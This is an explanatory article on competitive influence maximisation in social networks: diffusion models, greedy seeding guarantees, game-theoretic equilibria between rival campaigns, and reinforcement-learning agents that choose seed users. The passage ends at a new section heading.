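# Reinforcement-learning agents that compete to spread opinions in online social networks

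## What are influence maximisation and reinforcement learning?

Influence maximisation is the problem of choosing a few people in a social network so that a message starting with them reaches as many others as possible. In competitive influence maximisation, two or more parties do this at once in the same network with rival messages. Computer scientists began studying the one-party problem in the early 2000s, mostly with advertising in mind. Since 2015 some of them have used reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error which choices work best, to choose the people.

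Suppose a town is about to vote on a tram line. One campaign supports the line, another opposes it, and both want to reach the 4,000 residents who use the same local social network. Each campaign can afford to win over only three users, who will then pass its message to their contacts, some of whom will pass it on again. The three users with the most contacts may not be the best choice, because the other campaign can see them too, and two popular users who share most of their contacts reach few more people than one of them would alone.

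The network in this example is a graph, which is a set of users (called nodes in the literature) and the links between them. A seed user is one whom a party picks to start spreading its message, and the party's budget is the number of seed users it can pick. Comparing different choices of seed users also requires a diffusion model, the rule for how a message passes from user to user in a simulation.

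### How a message spreads

Most of this field builds on two diffusion models. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos presented both together in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (2003) and defined influence maximisation in the form still used.

In the independent cascade model, every link has a probability. The seeds start out active, meaning that they have adopted the message. When a user becomes active, they get one chance, in the next step, to activate each inactive contact. Each attempt succeeds with the link's probability, regardless of what has happened before. The process ends when no attempts remain.

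Suppose there are five users named Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dev and Eli. Messages can pass from Ana to Ben and to Cleo, from Ben to Dev, from Cleo to Dev, and from Dev to Eli, each time with probability 1/2. Ana is the only seed. In one run, Ana might activate Ben but not Cleo. Ben then activates Dev, Dev fails to activate Eli, and the run ends with three active users. Another run could go differently, so we calculate the average number of active users. Ben and Cleo each become active in half of runs. A message can reach Dev by two routes, each of which works with probability 1/4. Both routes fail with probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, so Dev becomes active in 7/16 of runs, and Eli in half of those. Counting Ana, the expected total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 7/16 + 7/32, or about 2.66 users.

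In the linear threshold model, a user's active contacts exert a combined influence instead of making separate attempts. Each user gives every contact a weight, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and draws a random threshold between 0 and 1. At every step, a user becomes active, and stays active, if the combined weight of their active contacts is at or above their threshold. If Dev gives Ben and Cleo a weight of 0.5 each and draws a threshold of 0.4, Dev becomes active once either of them is. With a threshold of 0.7, Dev needs both to be active, a pattern that researchers call complex contagion. The thresholds are random because nobody knows people's real ones, so Kempe and colleagues average over all the values they might have.

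### Choosing the best seeds

The function σ(A) gives the expected number of active users at the end of the process when the set of users A starts it. Kempe and colleagues define the influence maximisation problem as finding, for a given number k, the set of k users with the largest σ.

Checking every possible choice of seeds is infeasible, since there are roughly 3 × 10²⁹ ways to pick ten seeds in a network of 4,000 users. A clever method might skip nearly all of them, but the problem is NP-hard, which means that no fast exact method exists unless P = NP, and few computer scientists believe that. The proof rewrites Set Cover, a problem already known to be NP-hard, as a seeding problem. Set Cover is the problem of deciding whether some k sets from a list together contain all n elements of a larger collection. The corresponding network has one user for each set and one for each element, and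 each set's user always activates the users for its elements. Then k seeds can activate n + k users exactly when k sets cover all n elements. A fast method for finding the best seeds would therefore also solve Set Cover quickly.

The five-user example has a property that makes the problem manageable. The table gives each user's expected spread as the only seed, and how much that user adds when Ana is already a seed.

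| User | Spread as the only seed | Gain when added to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.66 | – |
| Ben | 1.75 | 0.78 |
| Cleo | 1.75 | 0.78 |
| Dev | 1.50 | 0.84 |
| Eli | 1.00 | 0.78 |

Every other user adds less to σ when Ana is already a seed than when seeded alone, because Ana's message would have reached them some of the time anyway. This property is called diminishing returns, or submodularity: if S is part of a larger set T, then adding a user v to S raises σ by at least as much as adding v to T does. In symbols, σ(S ∪ {v}) − σ(S) ≥ σ(T ∪ {v}) − σ(T). The ranking of users can also change, as Dev is the better partner for Ana even though Ben is the better lone seed. A campaign that ranked the users once and took the top two would therefore choose the wrong second user.

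To prove submodularity for independent cascades, we can flip the coin for every link before the process starts and call a link live if its flip succeeds. A user ends up active exactly when a path of live links leads to them from a seed. For any one set of flips, the gain from adding v is the number of users whom v reaches and the existing seeds do not. This number cannot increase as more seeds are added. σ is an average over all possible sets of flips, and averaging preserves the inequality.

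Diminishing returns are harder to prove for the linear threshold model because they can fail once the thresholds have definite values. If Dev's threshold is 0.7, for example, Ben and Cleo can persuade Dev only together. Kempe and colleagues solve this by showing that the model, averaged over the random thresholds, gives the same results as one in which each user picks at most one incoming link to be live, with a probability equal to its weight. The path argument then applies again. This proof depends on the assumption that thresholds are random and evenly spread. For models with a known threshold, such as one half for everybody, the same paper shows that no efficient method can guarantee even a roughly good answer unless P = NP.

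Because spread is submodular, a simple greedy method always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible spread, where e is the base of natural logarithms. The method picks the user with the largest spread, then repeatedly adds the user who increases the spread most, until the budget runs out. At any step, adding all k seeds from the best possible set would close the gap between the greedy set's spread and the best possible spread. By diminishing returns, at least one of those seeds alone would close at least 1/k of the gap, and the greedy pick does at least as well. Each pick therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap, and k picks leave at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of it. This bound is a quarter for two seeds and rises towards 1/e, about 37%, as k grows.

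In practice this figure is lower by a small amount, usually written ε, because the method can only estimate the values of σ it needs. Computing σ exactly is intractable in both models, as Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025) point out in their survey, *Opinion Dynamics*. To estimate σ, Kempe and colleagues simulated the process 10,000 times for every set they evaluated.

The 63% is only a guaranteed minimum, so it doesn't show how greedy selection compares with a seeding heuristic, a fixed rule such as "take the user with the most links". To compare them, the same authors ran experiments on a network of 10,748 physicists, linked by co-authorship, with up to 30 seeds. Under linear thresholds, greedy selection reached about 18% more people than taking the physicists with the most links, and over 40% more than taking those with the shortest average distance to everyone else. The authors suggest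 that many of the best-connected or most central physicists may be in the same cluster, which makes seeding all of them unnecessary. In an independent cascade with a 10% chance on each link, random picks overtook both heuristics beyond 12 seeds, because the first good seed already activated almost a quarter of the network, including the other hubs. The links came from real publications, but the authors chose the probabilities and weights themselves and nobody measured whether the physicists had persuaded one another, so the results only compare algorithms.

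The greedy method is slow because it runs thousands of simulations for each candidate, and much later work went into speeding it up. One approach works backwards. It picks a user at random, traces which users could have reached that user, and looks for seeds that appear in many such traces. *Maximizing Social Influence in Almost Linear Time* (2026) proves that the 1 − 1/e − ε guarantee can be achieved in time that grows almost in proportion to the number of users plus links, whatever the budget. Zhang proved the same result in parallel, through interactions with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. *Budget-Independent Influence Maximization in Nearly Linear Time* (2026) limits the computation needed for the backward searches by drawing users at random, weighted by how much computation their searches take, instead of first looking for an influential starting set as earlier methods did. A single campaign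 that knows the whole graph and the probabilities on it can therefore now find near-best seeds quickly, even on very large networks.

### Two messages in one network

Each tram campaign, however, has a rival. With two messages in the graph, the diffusion model also needs a rule for when both persuade the same user at the same step. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2015), in the journal version of *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, describe this as the main challenge in extending diffusion models to several influences.

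The competitive linear threshold model is the version that matters most for learning agents. *Influence Blocking Maximization in Social Networks under the Competitive Linear Threshold Model* (He, Song and colleagues, 2011) defines it for a positive and a negative message. Every link has a weight for each message, and every user draws a threshold for each. The messages spread separately, each by the ordinary threshold rule. A user who reaches only one threshold adopts that message permanently. A user who reaches both in the same step adopts the negative one. He, Song and colleagues justify this rule by arguing that bad news sticks and rumours are hard to fight.

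*Addressing Competitive Influence Maximization on Unknown Social Network with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses the same name for a somewhat different rule. Each user has one threshold and each link has one weight, and if both sides pass the threshold, the side with the greater total weight wins. Suppose Dev's threshold is 0.3, and his links to contacts who support the tram have a total weight of 0.4, while his links to those who oppose it total 0.5. Both sides pass the threshold, and Dev joins the opponents. If both totals were 0.4, he would join whichever party the simulation lists first. Under the rule of He and colleagues, if both thresholds are reached in the same step, Dev joins the negative side regardless of the weights.

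Independent cascades also need a tie rule. *Online Competitive Influence Maximization* (2020) covers a dominance rule, under which one fixed party wins every tie, and a proportional rule. Under the proportional rule, each user puts their contacts in random order and, in a tie, follows the first contact in that order who brings a message. If four contacts bring messages and three of them support the same party, that party wins the tie with probability 3/4.

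The choice of tie rule may have little effect on how methods rank. *Time-Critical Adversarial Influence Blocking Maximization* (2025) tested ways of placing seeds to contain the damage from 100 hostile seeds within three steps, under several tie rules. The paper's own method beat the other fast methods except on one network, where two of them did about 2% better under two of the rules. Seeding by number of links came last.

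Competition has larger consequences for the theory. Borodin and colleagues showed that a party's own spread is no longer submodular in the competitive linear threshold model. In the tram case, one seed may hold a user whom the opponents would otherwise have taken, and so open a path for a second seed's message. The first seed then makes the second worth more, which is the reverse of diminishing returns, so the proof of the 63% guarantee fails. By contrast, He and colleagues prove that diminishing returns still hold, and the greedy guarantee with them, when a party aims only to keep users from adopting a rival's message, such as a rumour.

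That guarantee also assumes the rival's seeds are fixed. If the rival reacts, each side's best choice depends on the other's, and the problem becomes finding an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no side can gain by changing only its own.

### Users who change their minds

In the models described so far, a user is either active or inactive, and an active user stays active. This suits buying a phone or hearing a piece of news, but it suits opinions about a tram line less well, since people can lean one way, hesitate, and return to their earlier view. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics*, note that one can treat this sort of contagion as the simplest case of opinion change, with two possible states, but that studies of it often focus on states nobody leaves.

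An opinion model is a rule for how a user's opinion changes after they hear from others. In the DeGroot model, each opinion is a number, and at every step each user moves to a weighted average of their contacts' opinions. In the voter model, there are only two opinions, and at every step each user copies the opinion of one randomly chosen contact. Users in the voter model can switch back to an earlier opinion, so whether opinions can reverse doesn't depend on whether they come in degrees.

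The best seeds can depend on the choice of model. Shirzadi and colleagues report a result by Even-Dar and Shapira that choosing the users with the most links is optimal under the voter model when there is only one party. Greedy selection beat this same rule by 18% among the physicists. When the voter model includes competing products, finding the best seeds is NP-hard again.

*Uncertainty-Aware Influence Maximization* (Zhang, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) uses a graded model of opinion for a contest between a "true party" and a "false party", named for the kind of information they spread. Each user's opinion has three parts that add up to 1: belief in the true message, disbelief, and uncertainty. To count supporters, the model divides each user's uncertainty between the parties according to the user's prior leaning, then assigns the user to whichever party has more than half. A user with belief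 0.3, disbelief 0.2, uncertainty 0.5 and no leaning counts as a supporter of the true party, with a score of 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. A few more messages from the false party could reverse that, because only the seeds have fixed opinions.

### Learning to choose seeds

Real campaigns rarely spend their whole budget on the first day, and instead seed a few users, see what happens and then seed more. In *Multi-Round Influence Maximization (Extended Version)*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) derived guarantees for greedy seeding by one party over several rounds. The greedy method is guaranteed half of the best possible spread if the planner weighs candidates for all rounds together, and about 46% if the planner fills one round at a time. In their experiments, planning every round in advance did about as well as waiting for results and adapting, but the planner had no rival. A rival makes waiting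 more valuable because a party that waits can also see the rival's next move.

Reinforcement learning relies on practice rather than guarantees of this kind. An agent repeats the seeding task in simulation and adjusts its choices towards those that turned out well. Ali and colleagues trained their agent for hundreds of thousands of repetitions on a small network before moving it to a larger one.

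Four terms describe the set-up. The state is the situation in which the agent has to choose. Ali and colleagues summarise it in five numbers, including how many users are still inactive and the largest number of links that any known inactive user has. An action is something the agent can do in that state. In both Ali's and Zhang's experiments, the agent chooses a seeding heuristic, which determines the user to seed. The reward is a number that the simulation returns after an action. The policy is the rule the agent learns for choosing an action based on what it observes.

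The reward has to be chosen carefully because it defines what counts as a good outcome. Ali and colleagues reward their agent only in the last round, with one point for every user it has won. This matches the goal exactly, but the agent has to work out which of its earlier picks led to the points. To make learning easier, Zhang and colleagues give a reward every round, equal to the change in the party's number of supporters. Over a whole game those changes add up to the final count minus the starting count, so the two schemes reward the same thing as long as every round counts equally.

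Most reinforcement learning discounts later rewards by multiplying a reward that lies t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a number a little below 1. With γ = 0.95, a supporter won ten rounds from now counts 0.60 times as much as one won now. Zhang and colleagues set γ to 0.95, but their printed formula does the reverse. It gives the last of 50 rounds a weight of 0.95 and the first a weight of about 0.08, so late gains count most. This may be the more sensible weighting for a campaign that cares about opinion on polling day.

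Q-learning is one way to arrive at a policy. The agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses well from then on. After each action, it moves this estimate part of the way towards a target, which is the reward it just received plus γ times its highest estimate for the next state. Suppose the estimate is 20 users, the action brings no immediate reward, and the highest estimate for the next state is 30. With γ = 0.95 the target is 28.5, and an agent that moves a tenth of the way revises 20 to 20.85. Over many games, these updates pass the value of the final outcome back to the choices that led to it. When there are too many states to list, a neural network called a deep Q-network computes the estimates. *A Survey on Influence Maximization* (2022) describes early work that used Q-learning to train an agent against a rival whose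 strategy was known.

PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation, adjusts the policy directly. One neural network, the actor, gives a probability to each action, and another, the critic, predicts how much reward will follow from a state. Training makes an action more likely if it leads to more reward than the critic predicted, and less likely if it leads to less. A lucky batch of games could change the policy too much, so PPO limits how much an update can gain by moving a probability far from its old value. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at a 20% change relative to the old value. If the actor had been choosing "take the user with the most links" 25% of the time and the choice did better than predicted, an update would gain nothing more by raising that probability above 30% until the next batch of games.

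Under partial observability, an agent sees only part of the state of its world, in this case part of the graph. For instance, Ali and colleagues' agent starts with a list of users and few of their links, while messages in the simulation travel along all the links.

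## What does game theory say when rivals choose seeds against each other?

Suppose the town's network consists of two separate groups, one of 7 users and one of 5. Each group has a hub, a user linked to everyone else in the group. The two tram campaigns choose one seed each, at the same time. If only one campaign picks a group's hub, it wins the whole group, and if both pick the same hub, they split that group evenly. The table shows how many users each campaign wins, with the supporters' number first.

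| | Opponents seed the hub of 7 | Opponents seed the hub of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters seed the hub of 7 | 3.5 and 3.5 | 7 and 5 |
| Supporters seed the hub of 5 | 5 and 7 | 2.5 and 2.5 |

If the opponents take the larger group, the supporters do better with 5 users to themselves than with half of 7. If the opponents take the smaller group, the supporters do better with the larger one. The game therefore has two equilibria in which the parties take different hubs, and their messages reach all 12 users. In a third equilibrium, each party chooses at random, with a 75% chance of taking the larger group. A party then reaches 4.375 users on average with either hub, so neither has a reason to change. But the parties often choose the same hub, and together they reach only 8.75 users on average.

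If the second group has 3 users instead of 5, half of the larger group is worth more than all of the smaller one, so each party does best by choosing the large hub whatever the other does. Both choose it, and together they reach 7 of the 10 users.

The town's real network is too large for a table like this. A campaign choosing three seeds from 4,000 users has about 10 billion options, so the table would need about 10²⁰ cells. Theorists have instead looked for results that hold on every graph, such as how much a party can be sure of winning and how wasteful an equilibrium can be.

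### Choosing seeds after the rival

A party's choice is easiest when it already knows its rival's seeds. Bharathi, Kempe and Salek proved in 2007 that greedy selection then wins at least 63% of the most that the party could win. In their version of the independent cascade, a successful attempt takes a random amount of time, and each user adopts whichever message arrives first. Exact ties don't occur because the times vary continuously.

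The proof differs only slightly from the one for a single message. We first draw at random which links will work and how long each will take. For every possible seed, we can then list the users whom a message from that seed would reach before the rival's message does. The rival can't intercept the message on the way, because a rival message that reached some user on the route first could follow the rest of the route and reach the end first too. A party therefore wins exactly the users who appear on at least one of its seeds' lists. Diminishing returns then follow as they did for one message, and so does the greedy guarantee. Averaging over the rival's possible seeds too extends the result to a party that doesn't know those seeds but knows how likely each choice is.

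Moving second can be a large advantage. *Maximizing Influence in a Competitive Social Network* examines how many people a newcomer must target to capture a significant share of a market. Gautam (2025), in *Community-Based Efficient Algorithms for User-Driven Competitive Influence Maximization in Social Networks*, gives an example with 643 political blogs and 2,280 links. In this model, each user starts out leaning towards A, B or neither, and pauses before deciding. Someone who leans towards A ends up with B only if B has more weight than A among their contacts and that weight passes a higher threshold than A would need.

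A seeded 30 blogs, and B then chose 30 of its own. When B chose its seeds with an earlier method, it won 239 blogs and A won 125. A general-purpose optimisation program, running for up to ten minutes, found seeds that won B 430 blogs and left A with 31, one more than A had seeded. Part of this gap comes from the rules of the test, since A could not anticipate B's choices or respond to them.

A leader who expects a follower to reply has to choose the seeds with the best worst-case outcome. In a line of seven users whose links always work and take equal time, any seed reaches everyone if there is no rival, so spread alone gives no reason to prefer one. But if the leader seeds one end, a follower can seed the next user along and win six. If the leader seeds the middle, the follower can win only three. The follower's guarantee doesn't help the leader make this choice.

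### Why the greedy guarantee can fail

The proof above depends on both messages spreading over the same links at the same speed. Borodin, Filmus and Oren found in 2010 that diminishing returns can fail in competitive threshold models. This affects even a party that knows exactly where its rival has seeded.

In He and colleagues' version of the model, which gives each message separate weights, greedy selection can win far fewer users than the best choice of seeds. Suppose only four users are willing to speak for the tram: Fay, Gus, Hana and Ivo. Hana and Ivo would each persuade two friends who hear from nobody else, so each is worth 3 users. Fay's message can reach Max, who has 20 followers, in two steps through a neighbour. The opponents' message also reaches Max in two steps, through Gus, and the opponents win ties, so Fay alone brings in only herself and the neighbour. Gus alone brings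 in only himself, because Max listens to Gus's complaints about the tram but not to his praise of it. With two seeds to choose, greedy selection would pick Hana and Ivo and win 6 users. If the supporters seed Fay and Gus instead, the opponents lose their route to Max, and the supporters win Fay, the neighbour, Gus, Max and his 20 followers, or 24 users.

With a budget of two, greedy selection picks Hana and then Ivo, and ends with 6 users. It misses the better pair, Fay and Gus, because neither adds many users without the other. Gus adds 1 user on his own but 22 once Fay is a seed. If Max had 2,000 followers, greedy selection would still end with 6 users, so it can't guarantee any fixed percentage of the best possible result.

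A cleverer method would find Fay and Gus in this small example, but Borodin and colleagues also proved that no fast method can do well in general. For a broad family of competitive models, guaranteeing much more than the square root of the best possible result is NP-hard. If the best seeds would win 10,000 users, a fast method could guarantee only about 100. This limit concerns the worst possible graphs, and greedy selection may do far better on ordinary ones. Still, a party using greedy selection in such a model has to test it, because the proof of its performance guarantee no longer applies.

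Some threshold models avoid the problem. *Influence Maximization in Switching-Selection Threshold Models* (2014) considers two firms, red and blue, and splits a customer's decision into whether to adopt anything and, if so, which product. Diminishing returns hold if the chance of adopting rises linearly with the influence of all active contacts, and the choice of product depends linearly on the contacts who became active in the latest step. The paper also gives counterexamples showing that these restrictions are close to necessary. So whether the greedy guarantee still holds under competition depends on details of behaviour that nobody has measured in the town.

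### How much competition wastes

In the game with groups of 7 and 3, the parties reached only 7 of the 10 users they could have reached. The price of anarchy measures this kind of waste as the largest number of users the parties could reach together, divided by the number they reach at the worst equilibrium. Here it is 10/7, or about 1.43.

In competitive cascades such as Bharathi's, the price of anarchy is at most 2, on any graph and with any number of parties. Let E be the total reach at an equilibrium and O the total reach under the best joint plan. Suppose one party replaces its equilibrium seeds with those the joint plan would give it. It then wins at least the users whom nobody else would have reached. By diminishing returns, this is at least as many as the new seeds would add if every party's equilibrium seeds were still in place. No party can gain by switching at an equilibrium, so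 each already has at least that many users. Summed over the parties, this means E is at least the number of users that the whole joint plan would add to the equilibrium, which is at least O − E. So E ≥ O − E, and therefore O ≤ 2E.

The ratio can come close to 2 when there are many parties. For example, suppose ten parties have one seed each, and the network consists of a group of 10 users with a hub and nine users with no links. If all ten parties seed the hub, each expects to win one user. Switching to an isolated user would also win one, so no party gains by switching. Together they reach only 10 of the 19 users, which gives a price of anarchy of 1.9.

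Goyal, Heidari and Kearns worked out how far such limits extend beyond cascades, again separating whether a user adopts from which message they adopt. They found that the price of anarchy stays below a fixed limit on every network if local adoption has decreasing returns, meaning that each further contact who has adopted raises a user's own chance of adopting by less than the one before. If returns are not decreasing, there may be no limit.

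Suppose that in a group of 1,000, two hubs are linked to everyone else, and the others adopt a message only after hearing it from both hubs. Each party has one seed. If each party seeds a different hub, together they reach everybody and win 500 users each. But if each has seeded an isolated user outside the group, neither can gain by moving to a hub alone, because one hub can't persuade anyone by itself. This is also an equilibrium, and it reaches only two users. The price of anarchy is therefore 500, and it grows with the size of the group.

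The same paper introduced the budget multiplier, the ratio of users won divided by the ratio of budgets, which measures how far an equilibrium amplifies a difference in spending. Suppose the supporters have two seeds and the opponents have one, and a first layer of users hears from all three. If these users divide in proportion to the seeds, two thirds join the supporters. A second layer that hears from the whole first layer also divides 2 to 1, as does every later layer, so the multiplier is 1. Suppose instead that users favour the majority and divide in proportion to the squares of the numbers they hear from on each side. The first layer then divides 4 to 1, the second 16 to 1 and the third 256 to 1, so a campaign with twice the budget ends up with nearly everyone.

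Goyal, Heidari and Kearns proved that proportional choice keeps the multiplier below a fixed limit on every network, and that under other rules it can grow without limit. This may matter more for an election than the price of anarchy, because a small lead in money could decide the result if people tend to follow local majorities.

The price of anarchy also counts every user reached as a success, whichever party reached them. This value judgement suits selling phones better than spreading opinions. If one party spreads true information and the other false, an equilibrium that reaches everyone could be worse than one that misses many people.

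### Seeding to block a rival

A party may care less about winning users than about keeping them from its rival. Budak, Agrawal and El Abbadi studied this problem for independent cascades in 2011, where a party spreading the truth has to limit a false campaign already under way. The previous section described the guarantee that He and colleagues proved for the same aim under competitive linear thresholds.

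When both messages use the same links at the same speed, and the truth wins ties, the argument with lists applies again. Each possible seed for the true party has a list of the users it would reach no later than the rumour. Everyone on a chosen seed's list is safe, and everyone else the rumour can reach will believe it. The number of users saved therefore has diminishing returns, and greedy selection saves at least 63% as many users as the best choice of seeds would.

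This can fail if the truth travels less easily than the rumour. Suppose the rumour can reach Dev through Ben or through Cleo, while corrections never travel beyond the person who receives them. Seeding only Ben or only Cleo saves just that person, because Dev still hears the rumour from the other. Seeding both saves all three. As with Fay and Gus, a seed becomes more valuable once another is in place.

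Blocking and spreading can also call for different seeds. Gautam suggests blocking false news by treating the truth as product B and maximising its influence. But a seed that persuades 100 users whom the rumour would never have reached adds 100 to that measure without protecting anyone. A blocker needs seeds that reach users before the rumour does, which requires knowing where the rumour started.

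A blocker that doesn't know where the rumour starts has to guess. In the example with groups of 7 and 5, the false party seeds one hub and the true party tries to guess which. The false party wins nobody if the guess is right and the whole seeded group if it is wrong. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because the true party wants to match the false party's choice and the false party wants to avoid a match. At the only equilibrium, both choose at random. The true party guards the larger group with probability 7/12, and the false party attacks the smaller one with probability 7/12. The false party then wins 35/12 users on average, or about 2.9. If the true party could see the false party's seed before choosing, it would hold the false party to zero, so detecting the source saves about three of the twelve users on average.

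### Do rival campaigns cancel out?

Opinion models allow a user to be pulled both ways, so they are better suited than cascade models to studying whether two equally strong campaigns would neutralise each other and leave the town's opinions where they started.

*Opinion Dynamics with Multiple Adversaries* (Jalan and Papachristou, 2026) studies manipulators who are themselves users of the network and can have opposing aims. It uses the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which each person has a fixed inner opinion and an expressed one. The expressed opinion settles at a compromise between the person's inner opinion and what their contacts express. A manipulator behaves as if they held a different inner opinion, usually to draw their contacts towards the real one. Each manipulator tries to keep two squared distances small: the distance from their expressed opinion to those of their contacts, and the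 distance from it to their own true view.

In the smallest possible case, Kim and Leo are each other's only contact, and each gives equal weight to their own opinion and the other's. Kim's true opinion is 0 and Leo's is 1. The table gives the opinions they express at equilibrium, depending on who misreports.

| Who misreports | Kim expresses | Leo expresses | Average | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
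| Nobody | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Kim only | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

If only Kim misreports, her best choice is to act as if her inner opinion were −0.2. This pulls the average towards her view and lowers her cost from 0.111 to 0.100. If Leo misreports too, at the equilibrium Kim acts as if she believed −0.25 and Leo as if he believed 1.25. Their effects on the average cancel out, so it returns to where it was when both were honest. But the squared gap between them has more than doubled, and each now has a cost of 0.156, which is higher than when both were honest. Neither can lower their cost by becoming honest alone.

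Jalan and Papachristou computed the equilibria for three real networks: 548 Twitter users who discussed the 2013 Delhi election, with 3,638 links; 556 Reddit users from a politics forum, with 8,969 links; and 1,490 American political blogs, with 16,178 links. They estimated the Twitter and Reddit users' inner opinions from the tone of their posts, and assigned the blogs −1 for liberal and +1 for conservative. As misreporters, they chose the users with the highest eigenvector centrality, a score that is high for people with many well-connected contacts.

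They measured disagreement as the sum of squared gaps across all links, and polarisation as the sum of squared distances from the average opinion. Both could rise greatly. Even when only the top 1% misreported (six people in the Twitter network), the outcome could change by several orders of magnitude. The effects mostly shrank as users gave more weight to their own opinions. Adding manipulators sometimes reduced disagreement because their distortions offset one another.

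The paper also defines a price of misreporting, which is the total cost to all users at the manipulated equilibrium divided by the total cost when everybody is honest. For Kim and Leo it is about 1.4. The paper proves an upper limit on this price for the case where everyone misreports, but the limit is loose. It is about 10,000 for a network where people weigh their own opinion as Kim and Leo do and nobody has more than ten links.

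The authors conclude that competition often increases disagreement instead of neutralising it. Their ratios compare manipulated networks with honest ones, so they measure the harm from manipulation more directly than the harm from adding a second manipulator. Because the experiments apply hypothetical manipulation to real network links, they show that rival manipulators need not cancel each other out, but not how often they fail to on real platforms.

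Rivals can also put more effort into opposing each other without changing anyone's opinion. *Sparse One-Step-Ahead Optimal Control of Time-Varying Affine Opinion Networks* (Gentil and Bhaya, 2026) models outside players who each choose a few users at every step and push their opinions directly. Each player minimizes the squared distance between its target users' opinions and its goal, plus a penalty for the size of its push. Suppose two players target the same user, whose opinion is 0. One wants 0.5 and the other wants −0.5, and the penalty is half the square of the push. If each ignores the other, they push by one third in opposite directions and the opinion stays at 0. If each responds to the other, the pushes grow until both equal 1. The opinion still stays at 0, but each player's penalty is nine times as large because it rises with the square of the push.

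Gentil and Bhaya found the same pattern in a simulated network of ten users, where two players each had five targets and could push two of them at a time. They shared only one target. At equilibrium, both players pushed this user at every step, whereas players who ignored each other almost never did.

| How the players choose | Total cost to both players | Effort spent |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium at every step | 174.4 | 89.0 |
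| Each ignores the other | 146.2 | 34.4 |
| One planner chooses for both | 107.0 | 26.9 |

The equilibrium also left the players worse off than mutual ignorance in all ten of the other generated networks. This can happen because each player's equilibrium choice is only the best response to its rival's choice, so both can choose well and still harm each other.

The paper proves that every step of this game, unlike the blocking game above, has at least one equilibrium in which no player needs to randomise. The proof constructs a function, called a potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's cost whenever that one player changes its choice. At the function's lowest point no player can reduce its own cost alone, so that point is an equilibrium. The result holds for each step separately, with opinions frozen at their current values, and the paper does not claim that repeated play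 settles down as opinions move. *Optimal Multiphase Investment Strategies for Influencing Opinions in a Social Network* studies two camps that divide their budgets between two phases of a campaign. It shows that equilibria exist under certain assumptions and that a computer can find them efficiently.

Even one player's best response can be hard to find when influence continues throughout a campaign. *Multiagent Social Influence* (Tumu, Vasile and colleagues, 2025) models any number of outside players dividing a fixed budget of influence among users whose opinions follow the DeGroot model. Each player wants to bring the average opinion as close as possible to its own. Because the players keep promoting the same opinions indefinitely, the users' initial opinions have no effect in the long run. The best response has no simple formula, so the paper approximates it by solving a series of easier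 problems. On networks of 100 users, the resulting plans put most of the budget on the most central tenth of users. These plans scored 0.500 on the paper's measure, against 0.423 for a budget spread in proportion to centrality.

Careful targeting gained most when all the players had modest budgets. Beyond a certain point, raising everyone's budget reduced the advantage, because the rivals' spending outweighed the careful player's choices. Those rivals allocated their budgets at random, and a rival that also optimised might remove much of the advantage. Tumu and colleagues don't prove that an equilibrium exists.

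*When not to target negative ties?* (Chakraborty, Brede and colleagues, 2025) finds that a rival that watches can do more than that in networks where some people distrust each other. In the paper's version of the voter model, a user who listens to a distrusted contact adopts the opposite opinion, so persuading someone whom many others distrust can win supporters for the other side. The paper compares a campaign that knows which links are hostile with one that treats every link as friendly.

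Knowing which links were hostile helped a campaign against a rival that treated everybody alike. In a network of 4,734 traders from a Bitcoin marketplace who had rated each other, about 8.6% of the links were hostile. A campaign with a quarter of its rival's budget won 39.1% of this network if it knew about the hostile links and 35.8% if it didn't, a relative gain of 9%. In artificial networks with more hostile links, the gain reached almost 18% when the rival avoided users with such links.

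Information about the graph can lose its value when rivals see each other's choices. In a repeated version of the game, each side saw the other's allocation after every round and responded in the next. Only one side knew about the hostile links. When its budget was small, it avoided the users who had them. The uninformed rival saw this and moved its own budget away from the same users, so it benefited from the informed side's knowledge. The informed side ended with fewer votes than if it had known nothing. The same happened at some larger budgets, and the knowledge began to help again only when the informed side had about 100 times its rival's budget.

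### What a learning agent lacks

The theorems in this section apply to planners who know the graph, how messages spread, and either the rival's seeds or its aims. A learning agent usually lacks some of this information.

Even calculating σ, the expected spread, requires knowing the graph and the spread rules. Khim, Jog and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial Influence Maximization*, call the usual assumption of known spread parameters a significant shortcoming, and add that one might even doubt that a scientist knows the network. They also warn that seeds chosen to be safe under the independent cascade model may perform very poorly if people actually follow the linear threshold model.

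Their alternative is to play repeatedly and learn from the results. In each round the player picks seeds, and an adversary decides which links will carry the message, in any pattern. The player then sees what happened around the users it reached. Because the adversary's choices may be impossible to learn to predict, they compare the player's total spread with that of the best single set of seeds, chosen in hindsight and used in every round, rather than with the best possible spread. The shortfall is called regret. For one seed in a network of n users with two-way links, their method has an average regret per round, as a share of the network, that falls roughly as √(n/T) after T rounds.

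This guarantee is strong because it needs no diffusion model, but it takes many rounds to become useful. In the town's network of 4,000 users, it limits the shortfall to 10% of the network only after several hundred thousand rounds. No real campaign gets that many attempts. A simulation can run them, but that means assuming a diffusion model again.

Knowing how the rival plays matters more in some games than in others. In the blocking game, the true party can guard the larger group with probability 7/12 and hold the rumour to 35/12 users on average, whatever the false party does, because one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The contest for the groups of 7 and 5 has no such guarantee, because both parties can win or lose together. A party that follows the random equilibrium there wins about 3.9 users against a rival that always seeds the larger hub, but would win 5 by always seeding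 the smaller one. An agent that learned its rival's habit could win those extra users, at least until the rival noticed and changed. The regret bound of Khim and colleagues doesn't cover a rival that reacts in this way, because it applies only to an adversary that fixes its whole plan before the first round.

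## How does a learning agent choose seed users?

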